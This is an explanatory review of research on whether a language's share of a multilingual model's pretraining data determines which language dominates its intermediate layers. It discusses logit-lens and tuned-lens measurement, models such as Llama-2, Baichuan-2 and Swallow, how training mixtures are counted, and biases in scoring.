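# How a language's share of pretraining data relates to its dominance in a model's intermediate layers

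## The observation and the question it raises

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes many languages with one set of weights. Most of the best-known models learned largely from English text. When researchers look inside such a model while it translates a French word into Chinese, they often find that its internal states partway through the computation are closer to the English word than to the French or Chinese one. The usual explanation is that English shapes the middle of the model because it supplied most of the training text. This is plausible, but the best-known experiments behind it did not isolate the effect of the amount of English, because they did not vary that amount while holding the rest of the model fixed.

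### Tokens, layers and the logit lens

A tokenizer splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to the vector, drawing on earlier tokens in the text. The vector after a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

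Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A language's pretraining share is the fraction of the tokens in this text that are in that language. The intermediate layers sit between the early layers, which mainly process the input tokens, and the late layers, which mainly prepare the output token.

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the output matrix early, say at layer 20 of 32, and see which words the model would favour if the computation ended there. Researchers call this the logit lens (a "logit" is a score before its conversion into a probability). If the resulting words are English, the lens assigns English to that hidden state. The language that a probe of this kind assigns to a hidden state is the latent language, which may differ from the languages of the input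 and output. The latent language always depends on the probe used to measure it. The logit lens uses an output matrix that was trained for the last layer, and it can't detect anything in a hidden state that has no bearing on the next word.

### The experiment on Llama-2

Most later work starts from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. English made up 89.70% of Llama-2's training corpus, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. Because the corpus contained two trillion tokens, it still included 3.4 billion tokens of German and 2.6 billion of Chinese.

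It is hard to tell which language a list of probable tokens belongs to, since a token such as "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by using prompts that have one obvious next word in a known language. In the translation task, the model saw four words with their translations and then a fifth word without one. In the repetition task, it had to copy a word. In the cloze task, it had to fill the gap in a short descriptive sentence, such as one about something that people give as a gift and find in gardens. The main target languages were Chinese, German, French and Russian, with between 56 and 139 words each, excluding words that begin with the same token as their English equivalents. At each layer, the team compared the probability of the correct word in the target language with that of its English counterpart.

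With Chinese as the target, the translation and cloze tasks showed the same pattern in all three model sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). Through the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability, and the lens output was close to noise. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, then declined while the Chinese word's slowly rose, overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English led from about layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese led from there to the end. The source language never appeared in the translation task. When a German word was translated into Chinese, the English word became probable in the intermediate layers, but the German word's probability stayed at zero throughout.

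We can call English the anchor language here. An anchor language has the highest dominance when neither the input nor the output is in that language. Dominance is the fraction of latent-language probability that a probe assigns to one language over a specified range of layers.

The order was the same for German, French and Russian. The one exception in the main experiments was repeating Chinese words, where Chinese rose together with English or ahead of it. Mistral-7B, which is not a Llama model, behaved like Llama-2. Results for Estonian, which is scarce in the training data, were less consistent. Translation into Estonian went through English, but repeating Estonian words looked more like the Chinese exception, and on the cloze task the model never produced the right word in its final layer.

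Wendler and colleagues interpret Llama-2's intermediate layers as holding concepts that lie nearer to English words than to the words of other languages. On this reading, the model does not first translate into English and then start again from there. They stop short of concluding that it thinks in English because of the geometry of its hidden states. They measured how far a hidden state points in directions that affect the choice of the next token, on a scale where a typical output token's own vector scores 100%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score stayed around 20% while English led and rose to 30% only when the Chinese word took over. Most of the hidden state therefore lay in directions that the logit lens cannot detect. Later papers have not always distinguished between holding concepts that lie near English words and thinking in English. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, cites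 the experiment as evidence of an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon.

Wendler and colleagues also attribute the nearness of English to the model's overwhelming exposure to it in training, but only in a parenthesis. They did not vary that exposure in their experiment. They leave the effect of reducing English in the training mix to future work, and suggest applying their method to versions of Llama-2 that other developers had trained further on different languages.

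### A model with Chinese in the middle

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) turned the observation into a general claim in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They propose that a model places inputs with the same meaning near one another in its intermediate layers, whether the input is English, Chinese, program code or an image. They also propose that the dominant language of pretraining "anchors" this shared space, so a logit lens can partly decode it into that language. This second proposal bears on pretraining share because it implies that the logit lens should give a different reading for a model with a different dominant language.

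Wu and colleagues tested it on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 are English-dominant, Baichuan-2 is Chinese-dominant, and BLOOM is a multilingual model that they describe as having no dominant language. A preliminary test used 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Paired sentences had very similar hidden states in the middle layers, clearly closer than those of mismatched sentences. Their cosine similarity (a measure on which 1 means the same direction) rose above 0.8 at its highest. Paired sentences were also closer in BLOOM. The result supports a shared space but does not show which language, if any, anchors it.

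Wu and colleagues ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese through each model and estimated the latent language from the probabilities of all tokens, so the test did not depend on hand-picked words. When the two Llama models processed Chinese text, English was dominant in the intermediate layers and Chinese only in the final ones. When Baichuan-2 processed English text, its intermediate hidden states were closer to Chinese tokens. BLOOM showed no clear dominant language in its intermediate layers.

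The reversal in Baichuan-2 is the most useful result in either paper for studying the effect of data share. It rules out the idea that only English can dominate the intermediate layers, whether because of its grammar or its place in the world. It is also consistent with the idea that the quantity of data matters, since the dominant language changed along with the language the developers had favoured.

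Wu and colleagues also tested whether the shared space affects the model's output. While Llama-3 continued Spanish or Chinese text, they added to its hidden states the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad", to make the continuation more positive. English trigger words worked about as well as words in the language of the text, though the effects were small. With English words, the average sentiment score of Spanish continuations rose from 0.143 to 0.159, while that of Chinese ones barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.179. Steering in the negative direction lowered the Chinese score to 0.161. This is modest evidence that the shared space affects the output, but because it comes from English-heavy models, it cannot show how a language's share of pretraining data relates to its dominance.

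BLOOM's developers trained it on ROOTS, a corpus of 46 natural languages, according to *BLOOM* (2022). *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) puts English at 30.03% of that corpus, Simplified Chinese at 16.16% and French at 12.9%. English therefore has nearly twice the share of the next largest language, yet it did not appear as an anchor. A 30% share may be too small to produce one, but the logit lens may also have missed it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM because in more than half the layers its top prediction was often just the input token. Wu and colleagues inspected the closest tokens by hand and found mostly symbols without clear meaning. The logit lens results are therefore only weak evidence that BLOOM has no anchor language.

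### Why this is not yet a dose-response relation

The term "dose-response" comes from pharmacology. If a drug causes an effect, changing only the dose should change the effect in some regular way, and the resulting curve shows how much of the drug a given effect requires. Here the dose is a language's share of the pretraining data, and the response is its dominance in the intermediate layers.

The Llama-2 experiment tests only one share of English, 89.70%, because all three model sizes were trained on the same corpus. English in Llama-2 also differs from Chinese and Russian in much besides its share. Every Chinese test word in the repetition task was available as a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues noticed that the detour through English was less pronounced where such whole-word tokens existed, so the tokenizer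 may account for part of what looks like an effect of share. English is also related to German and French, and it supplies most of the keywords in program code. Probing one English-heavy model cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of share.

Wu and colleagues cover more than one language share, but each comes from a different model, and they group the models by category (English-dominant, Chinese-dominant, multilingual) rather than by the percentages needed to plot a curve. Their best-matched pair is Llama-2 and Baichuan-2, which have the same architecture and size. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), which compares language models with brain activity, uses the same pair for this reason, but describes the match as approximate because the training data also differ in composition and quality. It puts the Chinese share of Baichuan-2's data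 at about 55%, with further checks at 40% and 70%, which is a wide range. Even with exact figures, two models in which the language favoured in training dominates would fit a straight line, a step or almost any other rising curve.

Newer work covers more models but still does not establish how a language's dominance depends on its share of pretraining data. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined up to 12 models. In translation between languages other than English, they found English a strong competitor in the intermediate layers of Llama-2, a weaker one in Cohere's multilingual Aya-23, and a still weaker one in Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland. This pattern suggests that English's dominance rises with its share of the data, but the study did not rank the models by that share. Developers do not fully disclose their training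 mixtures, so Bayazit and colleagues ranked the models mainly by their accuracy on multilingual exam questions. The measured dominance of English also depends on the method. On the same hidden states, the logit lens gave English more weight than did a probe that identifies which language's typical region a hidden state falls in.

### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses describe how a language's share of pretraining data might relate to anchoring. The share-tracking hypothesis is that a language's dominance rises smoothly with its share. The threshold hypothesis is that a language becomes an anchor only once its share passes some level, and that further increases add little. The related-language hypothesis is that the anchor is a well-represented language similar to the input or output language, even if another language has a larger share.

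*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied LLM-jp, a model whose training text was half English and half Japanese. In the intermediate layers, English was the more probable of the two languages when the model had to produce French, but Japanese was more probable when it had to produce Chinese. The training shares were the same in both cases, so share alone cannot explain the switch.

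All three hypotheses are consistent with English being the anchor of Llama-2. Comparing more finished models would help, but even a smooth trend across them could mislead, because developers who change the language mix tend to change other things too. For example, among the models that Zhong and colleagues compared, Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and LLM-jp has one of 96,867. If English is less dominant in LLM-jp's intermediate layers, the cause could be its smaller share of English data, its larger vocabulary or both.

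A ratio sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in the proportions of the languages, removes that ambiguity. Experimenters can also use it to see whether dominance rises smoothly with a language's share of the data or jumps at a threshold, and can swap the two languages to see whether the curve depends on which one is English. Developers already run such sweeps to choose training data. The *Aquila2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a series of models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on different proportions of Chinese and English so that the team could choose a mix for a larger bilingual model. Roughly one part Chinese to two or three parts English gave the lower training loss. The team compared the models by loss and did not examine their latent language.

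## Establishing how much of each language a model was trained on

The Aquila2 team knew the proportions of Chinese and English in its training data because it had set them. Anyone comparing finished models has to rely on what developers publish. Some developers count documents while others count tokens, and some describe the text they collected rather than the text they trained on. These differences can change which language ranks second in a corpus, or which of two models appears to have been trained on more Japanese.

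### Tokens, bytes or documents

Tokens are the natural unit because a model learns by predicting one token at a time, so a language with twice as many tokens supplies twice as many predictions. But the count depends on the tokenizer. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 猫, the Japanese character for "cat", which Llama-2's tokenizer splits into three tokens, one for each byte. The researchers built Swallow, a version of Llama-2 with further training on Japanese, and added 11,176 Japanese entries to its vocabulary. This reduced the number of tokens in their Japanese web text by 56.2%.

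Suppose the old tokenizer splits a corpus into 900 billion English tokens and 100 billion Japanese tokens, so Japanese has a 10% share. With the larger vocabulary, the same Japanese text takes only 43.8 billion tokens, while the English count stays about the same. The Japanese share falls to 4.6% (43.8 out of 943.8).

Some tokenizers treat languages more evenly than others. *Apertus* (2025) compared four tokenizers on 55 languages and chose Mistral-Nemo's partly because the number of tokens it needed for the same content varied least across languages. This evenness makes language shares within one model easier to interpret, but comparing shares between models still requires a common tokenizer.

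Byte counts don't depend on the tokenizer, but they do depend on the writing system. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and most Chinese and Japanese characters three. A Russian text therefore has a higher byte count than a Polish text with the same number of letters. For Chinese, the effect is partly offset because one character often expresses what would take several letters in an alphabetic script.

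A document count ignores length, so a novel and a two-line forum post count equally. The best-known language table, in Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), appears to count documents. It covers languages that appear in more than 0.005% of documents, and *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) describes its figures as document-level. Counting documents rather than tokens hardly affects English's place at the top, but it can easily change the order of the languages below, where German has 0.17%, French 0.16%, Swedish 0.15%, and Chinese, Spanish and Russian 0.13% each. If the average Chinese document were a third longer than the average German one, Chinese would overtake German in tokens. Wendler and colleagues' figure of 2.6 billion Chinese tokens in Llama-2's training matches what we get by treating the document percentage as a token percentage.

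### Code, unidentified text and mixed pages

The Llama-2 developers labelled their data with fastText, a language identification tool, using a confidence threshold of 0.5. In their table, 8.38% of the data is "unknown", more than four times the combined 1.91% for the 26 named languages other than English. They say only that the unknown part consists partly of program code.

English therefore makes up 89.70% of the corpus if we count all the unknown text as non-English, 97.9% if we exclude the unknown text, and 98.1% if we count all of it as English. Code is arguably at least partly English because of its keywords and comments, but nobody outside Meta knows how much of the unknown 8.38% is code. The uncertainty is proportionally larger for languages with small shares. If just 1% of the unknown text were Japanese, the Japanese share would rise from 0.10% to 0.18%.

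Giving each document a single language label also hides any other text mixed into it. A Japanese web page with English menus, product names and a block of code counts wholly as Japanese, and an English textbook of French counts wholly as English. The hidden text may matter more than its quantity suggests, because passages with the same content in two languages show the model which words correspond. Fujii and colleagues cite earlier work that traces models' translation ability to such chance pairings. When they added about 22 million Japanese–English sentence pairs to the training data, scores rose by 9–24% for translation into Japanese and 14–51% for translation into English. A table of document languages would not show how much paired text a corpus contains.

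### The corpus and the sample

Developers seldom draw on a corpus evenly. They repeat some of it and skip much of the rest, so a language's share of the corpus can differ from its share of the tokens used in training. *Lemur* (2023) describes a 90-billion-token run of further training on Llama-2 in which the two shares differed greatly, though for programming languages. The run used 65.46 billion tokens of Python and 1.64 billion of Java, a ratio of 40 to 1. But it went through the Python data nearly three times and used only about 6% of the Java data. Dividing the tokens by the number of passes gives roughly 22 billion distinct tokens of Python and 27 billion of Java, so the corpus contained more Java than Python.

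For human languages, a common method is temperature sampling, which raises each language's share of the corpus to the power 1/τ, where τ is above 1, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) uses a τ of 3.3 in some of its experiments. At that setting, a language with a hundred times as much text as another gets only about four times as many training tokens. Temperature sampling shrinks the gaps between languages but keeps their order, which hand-picked weights such as Lemur's can reverse.

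The sampled share is the one to use here, because text that the training run skips cannot affect the model. It's still imperfect, since a third pass over the same text probably teaches a model less than new text would.

### Proportions and absolute amounts

A language's share of the training data can fall even when the amount of text in that language stays the same. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages, varying the amount of English in two ways. In one set of runs, they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, so adding English meant removing text in other languages. In the other, they kept the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English to it, up to a total of 225 billion, which reduced the non-English share to 40%.

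In the design with a fixed total, prediction error on non-English text began to rise once English passed about 40% of the mixture, but in the design with a fixed amount of non-English text, error remained largely unaffected even with English at 60%. The amount of text in a language therefore seems to matter more than its proportion for predicting text in that language. The same may not hold for dominance in the intermediate layers. Dominance is a relative measure, so a language's proportion could affect it even if proportion has little effect on prediction error.

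### The last stage or the whole history

The choice with the largest effect concerns continued-pretraining models, which learn mostly from one language first and then train further on another. Llama-2's pretraining covered about 2,000 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 2 billion, were Japanese (if we again treat document percentages as token percentages). To make Swallow, Fujii and colleagues trained Llama-2 on about 100 billion more tokens, of which 90% were Japanese, 5% were from English web pages and 5% were from English scientific papers.

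Japanese thus has a 90% share of the final stage. To get the lifetime share, we add up the Japanese tokens from both stages and divide by all the tokens:

(2 + 90) / (2,000 + 100) = 92 / 2,100 = 4.4%

English has 10% of the final stage and about 86% of the lifetime total.

The 4.4% figure combines token counts from two different tokenizers, and Swallow's enlarged vocabulary fits more Japanese text into each token. If the 56.2% reduction in token count holds for all of Swallow's Japanese data, its 90 billion tokens would have been about 205 billion with Llama-2's tokenizer, and the lifetime share would be 9.4%. That is more than double 4.4% but still far below 90%.

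The table below compares Swallow with three other models. The LLM-jp figures come from *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which gives a total of 300 billion tokens. PLaMo-13b is another English–Japanese model trained from scratch, on 1.5 trillion tokens, of which 180 billion are Japanese.

| Model | Japanese share, final stage | Japanese share, lifetime | Japanese tokens |
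|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 billion |
| PLaMo-13b | 12% | 12% | 180 billion |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | 150 billion |
| Swallow | 90% | 4.4% | 92 billion |

The top two places differ from column to column. Swallow has the highest share of Japanese data in its final training stage, but LLM-jp and PLaMo-13b both have higher shares across all of their training.

Swallow's Japanese share could be counted as 90% or as 4.4%, which is close to Llama-2's. The choice affects how to interpret the mixture of English and Japanese that Zhong and colleagues found in Swallow's intermediate layers. At 90%, the mixture suggests that English persists even when it is almost absent from the data, while at 4.4% it suggests that a small share of Japanese is enough for the language to appear in those layers.

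Both figures are imperfect. The lifetime share gives the first and last tokens equal weight, which has some support. When Foroutan and colleagues introduced languages in stages, error on the earlier languages rose for a while after each change, but by the end of training, error on the other languages was similar whatever the order. However, all of these schedules finished on the full mixture, while Swallow's finished on 90% Japanese, and the Swallow models averaged 2 to 5 points below Llama-2 on English tests. Recent text probably counts for more than its lifetime share implies. It therefore makes sense to give both figures for a continued-pretraining model, and not to fit a single curve through such models and models trained from scratch.

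Models trained from scratch can also be trained in stages. Apertus's developers changed its data mixture between phases and moved to their highest-quality sources for the last 1.5 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens. A single percentage for a language's share of Apertus's training data is therefore an average over several mixtures.

### Which models disclose a usable mixture

Few developers publish a full breakdown by language. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the pretraining documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families. One criterion required developers to report the share of documents in each language that makes up at least 1% of the data, and to explain how they identified the languages. Only two releases met it, including Llama-2 but not its successor, Llama-3.1. Meta's report on Llama-3.1 describes a language identification tool covering 176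 languages but divides the data only into general knowledge (50%), mathematics and reasoning (25%), code (17%) and multilingual text (8%).

None of the 14 open-source releases in the audit met the criterion either, including Apertus, BLOOM and three generations of OLMo, a family of open models. But all 14 include training code and describe their data well enough for outsiders to reconstruct it, so a researcher could count the languages in whatever unit the comparison needs. Apertus's developers, for example, put its non-English data at about 40%, spread over 1,811 languages, and have released the code that recreates the corpus. If someone does the counting, a reconstructable corpus is more useful for this purpose than a published table of document percentages.

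Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, collected figures for the models that feature most often in work on latent language:

| Model | English | Specialised language | Other | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie | 33.3% | 32.1% French | 34.6% | Training from scratch |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% | 48.6% Japanese | 7.4% | Training from scratch |
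| Jais-family | 59.0% | 29.4% Arabic | 11.6% | Training from scratch |
| Baichuan-2 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed (Chinese) | Undisclosed | – |
| Swallow | 10% | 90% Japanese | 0% | Further training of Llama-2 |
| ChineseLLaMA2 | 0% | 100% Chinese | 0% | Further training of Llama-2 |
| SambaLingo-Arabic | 25% | 75% Arabic | 0% | Further training of Llama-2 |
| Claire-Mistral | 0% | 100% French | 0% | Further training of Mistral |

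The three percentages for LLM-jp-3 add up to 101.8%, so at least one is wrong. Zhong and colleagues class Jais as a balanced model, but its training data has twice as much English as Arabic. Lucie comes closest to an even split between its two main languages, although they make up only about two-thirds of its data.

We can estimate a lifetime share for the models built on Llama-2, as we did for Swallow, but not for Claire-Mistral, because we don't have Mistral's own mixture. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) reports searching for the language distributions of Mistral and Qwen and finding neither. The lack of exact figures for Baichuan-2 is the most awkward gap, since the best evidence that a language other than English can dominate the intermediate layers comes from that model. Its developers have said that the data is mainly English and Chinese, but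 not in what proportions, so the Chinese share used in the brain-activity comparison is only an estimate.

### Guessing an undisclosed share

When developers don't publish a model's language breakdown, researchers have estimated it in several ways. One is to use the distribution of languages on the web. *MEXA* (2024) notes that this correlates with the training data of English-centric models but understates their share of English. Another is to sample a public part of the corpus. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* does this for the Falcon models, using about 320 million documents from their main web dataset, and warns that Falcon's developers also mixed in other sources. The weakest estimates are little more than informed guesses. *All Languages Matter* (2023) puts the non-English share of training data for Google's PaLM 2 at 30%, because its predecessor's share was 22% and PaLM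 2's was higher.

Researchers can also estimate a model's language mixture from its tokenizer. Most tokenizers start from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the merges depends on the languages in that sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate each language's share of the sample. But developers may build the tokenizer on different text from the model. For Llama-3, Meta extended an existing OpenAI tokenizer, and the method attributes 48.5% of the text behind the added merges to languages other than English. Meta reported that such languages made up "more than 5%" of the model's training data. The estimate shows that Meta wanted a more multilingual tokenizer, but is weak evidence about the training mixture.

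Multilingual test scores depend on much besides a language's share of the training data, though they are the most tempting substitute for it because anyone can test a finished model. Bayazit and colleagues ranked their models mainly by such scores. The three sizes of Llama-2 were trained on the same corpus, yet Fujii and colleagues measured average scores on Japanese tasks of 32.0, 39.6 and 48.3, rising with model size. PLaMo-13b was trained on about 90 times as much Japanese as Llama-2 but scored 29.2, against 39.6 for the Llama-2 model of the same size.

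Controlled runs support this. Foroutan and colleagues trained a series of 3-billion-parameter models, each on 40 billion tokens of English that made up 40% of the total. The average English score was 50.1 when the 25 other languages were in their natural proportions and 43.2 with temperature sampling, although the two models predicted English text almost equally well. In their runs with a fixed total number of tokens, non-English scores held up even where English made up so much of the mixture that prediction error was rising. Scores therefore do not always track a language's share of the training data.

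Estimating a model's share of Japanese training data from its score on Japanese questions also risks circularity. If the model handles those questions through concepts that lie close to English, its English training data may raise the score, which would lead a researcher to overestimate the Japanese share.

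## Measuring which language dominates the intermediate layers

Researchers have to infer which language dominates the intermediate layers because nothing in a model records which language a hidden state is in. The choices they make in inferring it can change a language's measured dominance by tens of percentage points.

To measure dominance with the logit lens, a researcher chooses a task whose input and output exclude the language suspected of dominating the intermediate layers, then fixes the range of layers and the list of candidate languages before looking at any results. At each layer, the researcher scores each candidate based on the probability the lens assigns to that language's version of the answer, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get a percentage. English's dominance, for example, is its average percentage over all prompts and all layers in the range.

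### Task, layers and candidates

If the task is to translate French into English, English words may appear in the intermediate layers only because the answer is in English. Translating French into Chinese rules out that explanation. Wendler and colleagues also labelled the languages by their own names ("Français", "中文"), so these prompts contained no English. A test of whether English or Chinese dominates the intermediate layers has to avoid both languages, for example by asking for Arabic translations of Russian words.

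The choice of layer range affects how dominant a language appears, because the leading language changes with depth. In the 80-layer Llama-2 model, for example, English led only from about layer 41 to layer 70. English therefore leads throughout the third quarter of the model (layers 41 to 60), while the last quarter (61 to 80) is half English and half Chinese, and the middle half (21 to 60) is half near-noise and half English. Anyone who picks the range after seeing the curves can get strong or weak English dominance from the same run.

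Published studies measure dominance over different ranges of layers. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) uses the latter half of the intermediate layers, while Bayazit and colleagues mostly report the third and fourth quarters separately. In *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Shani and Basirat (2025) focused on layers 3–14 of one 24-layer model and 5–18 of another, because their probe was least accurate at telling languages apart there. That is a sensible place to look for one language absorbing others, but they chose the range based on their data. For models of different depths, it's best to fix the range as a fraction of the total number of layers and also report the full layer-by-layer curve.

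The list of candidate languages affects the results because the percentages have to add up to 100. If we test a Japanese-specialised model on French-to-Chinese translation and leave Japanese off the list, English can get the highest percentage however probable the Japanese word is. Longer lists also lower every language's percentage. An even split gives each language 11% with nine candidates and under 5% with 21, and Bayazit and colleagues found lower percentages for the top language when they went from nine to 21.

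Some languages are hard to tell apart by their tokens. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to Japanese-specialised models but reported only the split between English and non-English tokens, because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters.

### Scoring an answer that may take several tokens

Wendler and colleagues' first-token score adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the answer in a given language. If w is the answer in language L, then

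s(L) = sum of P(t) over every token t that can begin w

where P(t) is the probability that the lens gives to token t at that layer. In Llama-2's vocabulary, eight tokens can begin the word "flower". Three of them are "f", "fl" and "flow", and the other five start with a space: " f", " fl", " flo", " flow" and " flower". The Chinese word, 花, has only two possible first tokens, which are the character itself and the first of the three bytes that encode it.

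Short tokens are ambiguous. "fl" begins both the English word "flower" and the French word "fleur", so its probability counts for both languages if French is a candidate. The first byte of 花 also begins 4,095 other characters. Wendler and colleagues excluded words that share an opening token with their English equivalents, but Bayazit and colleagues kept them, which probably raises English's score for languages such as French and Spanish.

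A language can also score higher just because its answer has more possible opening tokens. Suppose an early layer contains no information about the answer, so the lens spreads its probability evenly over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. If the answer has eight possible opening tokens in English and two in Chinese, English scores 8/32,000 and Chinese 2/32,000. English then gets 80% of their combined score and Chinese 20%.

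Zhong and colleagues, in their study of models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic, scored the whole word instead. They took the lens probability of its first token, fed that token to the model, took the probability of the second token, and so on. The score is the product of these probabilities:

s(L) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product can distinguish words that start alike. The Japanese and Chinese words for "music", 音楽 and 音乐, share their first character, so a first-token score counts that character for both languages. The product also includes the second character, which differs.

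But the product penalises words that the tokenizer splits into more pieces. Suppose every token in every language has a probability of 0.5:

| Answer | Calculation | Score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Japanese, three tokens | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.125 | 20% |

The model assigns each token the same probability, yet English scores four times as high. This could create a false correlation between a language's share of pretraining data and its measured dominance, because developers who train on a lot of Japanese tend to include more Japanese tokens in the vocabulary. Japanese words are then split into fewer tokens and score higher, regardless of what the hidden states contain.

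One possible correction is to take the nth root of the product, which gives 0.5 for both words in this example. But this can overcorrect, because the end of a word is often almost certain once its first token is known. If the three Japanese tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.98 and 0.98, the product is 0.48, close to the English score, but the cube root is 0.78. Feeding in the first Japanese token also reveals that the answer is in Japanese, so the later probabilities measure how well the model can finish a Japanese word more than which language it favoured. Using only words that take one token in every candidate language avoids these problems, but few words qualify when the languages use different scripts.

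Studies also differ in which words they count. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in each of 13 languages. This counts a hidden state as English even if it is nearer to "blossom" than to "flower", but it favours languages with longer lists of synonyms.

### Turning scores into percentages

The scores do not add up to 1, because most of the vocabulary cannot begin the answer in any candidate language. Suppose that, at one layer of a French-to-Chinese task, English scores 0.020, French 0.005 and Chinese 0.001. The total is 0.026, so the percentages are:

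- English: 0.020 / 0.026 = 77%
- French: 0.005 / 0.026 = 19%
- Chinese: 0.001 / 0.026 = 4%

English appears to dominate, but 97.4% of the probability is on tokens unrelated to the answer in any of the three languages. Raw scores ten times as large would give the same percentages but much stronger evidence, so the raw total should appear next to the percentages. The Aya-23 study uses a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, and none of the scores in this example would pass it.

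The result also depends on whether we calculate each language's share before or after combining prompts. Suppose one prompt gives English 0.40 and Chinese 0.10, while another gives English 0.001 and Chinese 0.009. English has 80% of the first prompt's total and 10% of the second's, for an average of 45%. If we add up the raw scores before dividing, English has 0.401 out of 0.510, or 79%. The first method counts every prompt equally, even those where the lens gives both languages scores near zero, while the second gives more weight to prompts with high scores, so a few of them can determine the result. Either method is defensible, but a paper has to state which one it used.

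### A bias in the output matrix

All these scores depend on the output matrix, which may favour languages with large shares of the pretraining data. A token's score before conversion to a probability is the length of the hidden state times the length of the token's vector in the output matrix times the cosine of the angle between them. A token can therefore score highly because its vector is long, even if the hidden state doesn't point closely towards it.

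Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured these lengths in *Language Confusion Gate* while studying why models slip into the wrong language. They took the longest 5% of token vectors in each model and calculated what share of each script group's tokens was among them. If length were unrelated to language, that share would be about 5% for every group. In Qwen3-8B, it was 10.7% for Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.6% for Latin-script tokens and 0.14% for tokens in all other scripts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 4.4%, 6.0% and 1.3%, respectively.

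Small differences in the lengths of token vectors can change the probabilities a lot, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is exponential. In the largest Llama-2 model, Wendler and colleagues found that the lengths had a mean of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23, or about 15% of the mean. Suppose two tokens' vectors are at the same angle to the hidden state, but one is 15% longer. If the token with the shorter vector scores 10, the other scores 11.5 and gets about 4.5 times the probability.

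Vector length could confound tests of the share-tracking hypothesis, because more training text in a language might lengthen its token vectors. Longer vectors would raise the language's logit lens score in every layer without any change in how the model represents meaning. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each token's score by the length of its vector, and the same correction would be easy to apply to latent-language measurements. It would still leave some questions open. They combine English with French and German in their Latin group, and they note that vector length cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, because both have long vectors.

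### The tuned lens

The logit lens also assumes that intermediate hidden states use the same format as final ones. Belrose and colleagues tested this on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once with the logit lens and once at the final layer. At most layers, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two models from one family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The much larger gap in GPT-Neo shows that the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens, whatever the text was about.

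Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction before the output matrix. For a hidden state h at a given layer, it computes

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

where A is a matrix that can rotate and stretch the hidden state, and b is a vector that shifts it. Each layer has its own A and b. Training starts with a correction that changes nothing. It then runs text through the frozen model and adjusts A and b so that the lens's prediction at that layer moves closer to the model's final prediction. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The result had much less bias than the logit lens and also worked on BLOOM, where the logit lens had failed.

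The tuned lens's training target is, however, a serious drawback for studying latent language. Suppose the model is translating "fleur" into Chinese and a middle layer's hidden state lies near "flower". The final prediction is 花, so training rewards a correction that turns that state into a prediction of 花. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for this reason, arguing that it would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes more generally that the learned correction may hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output.

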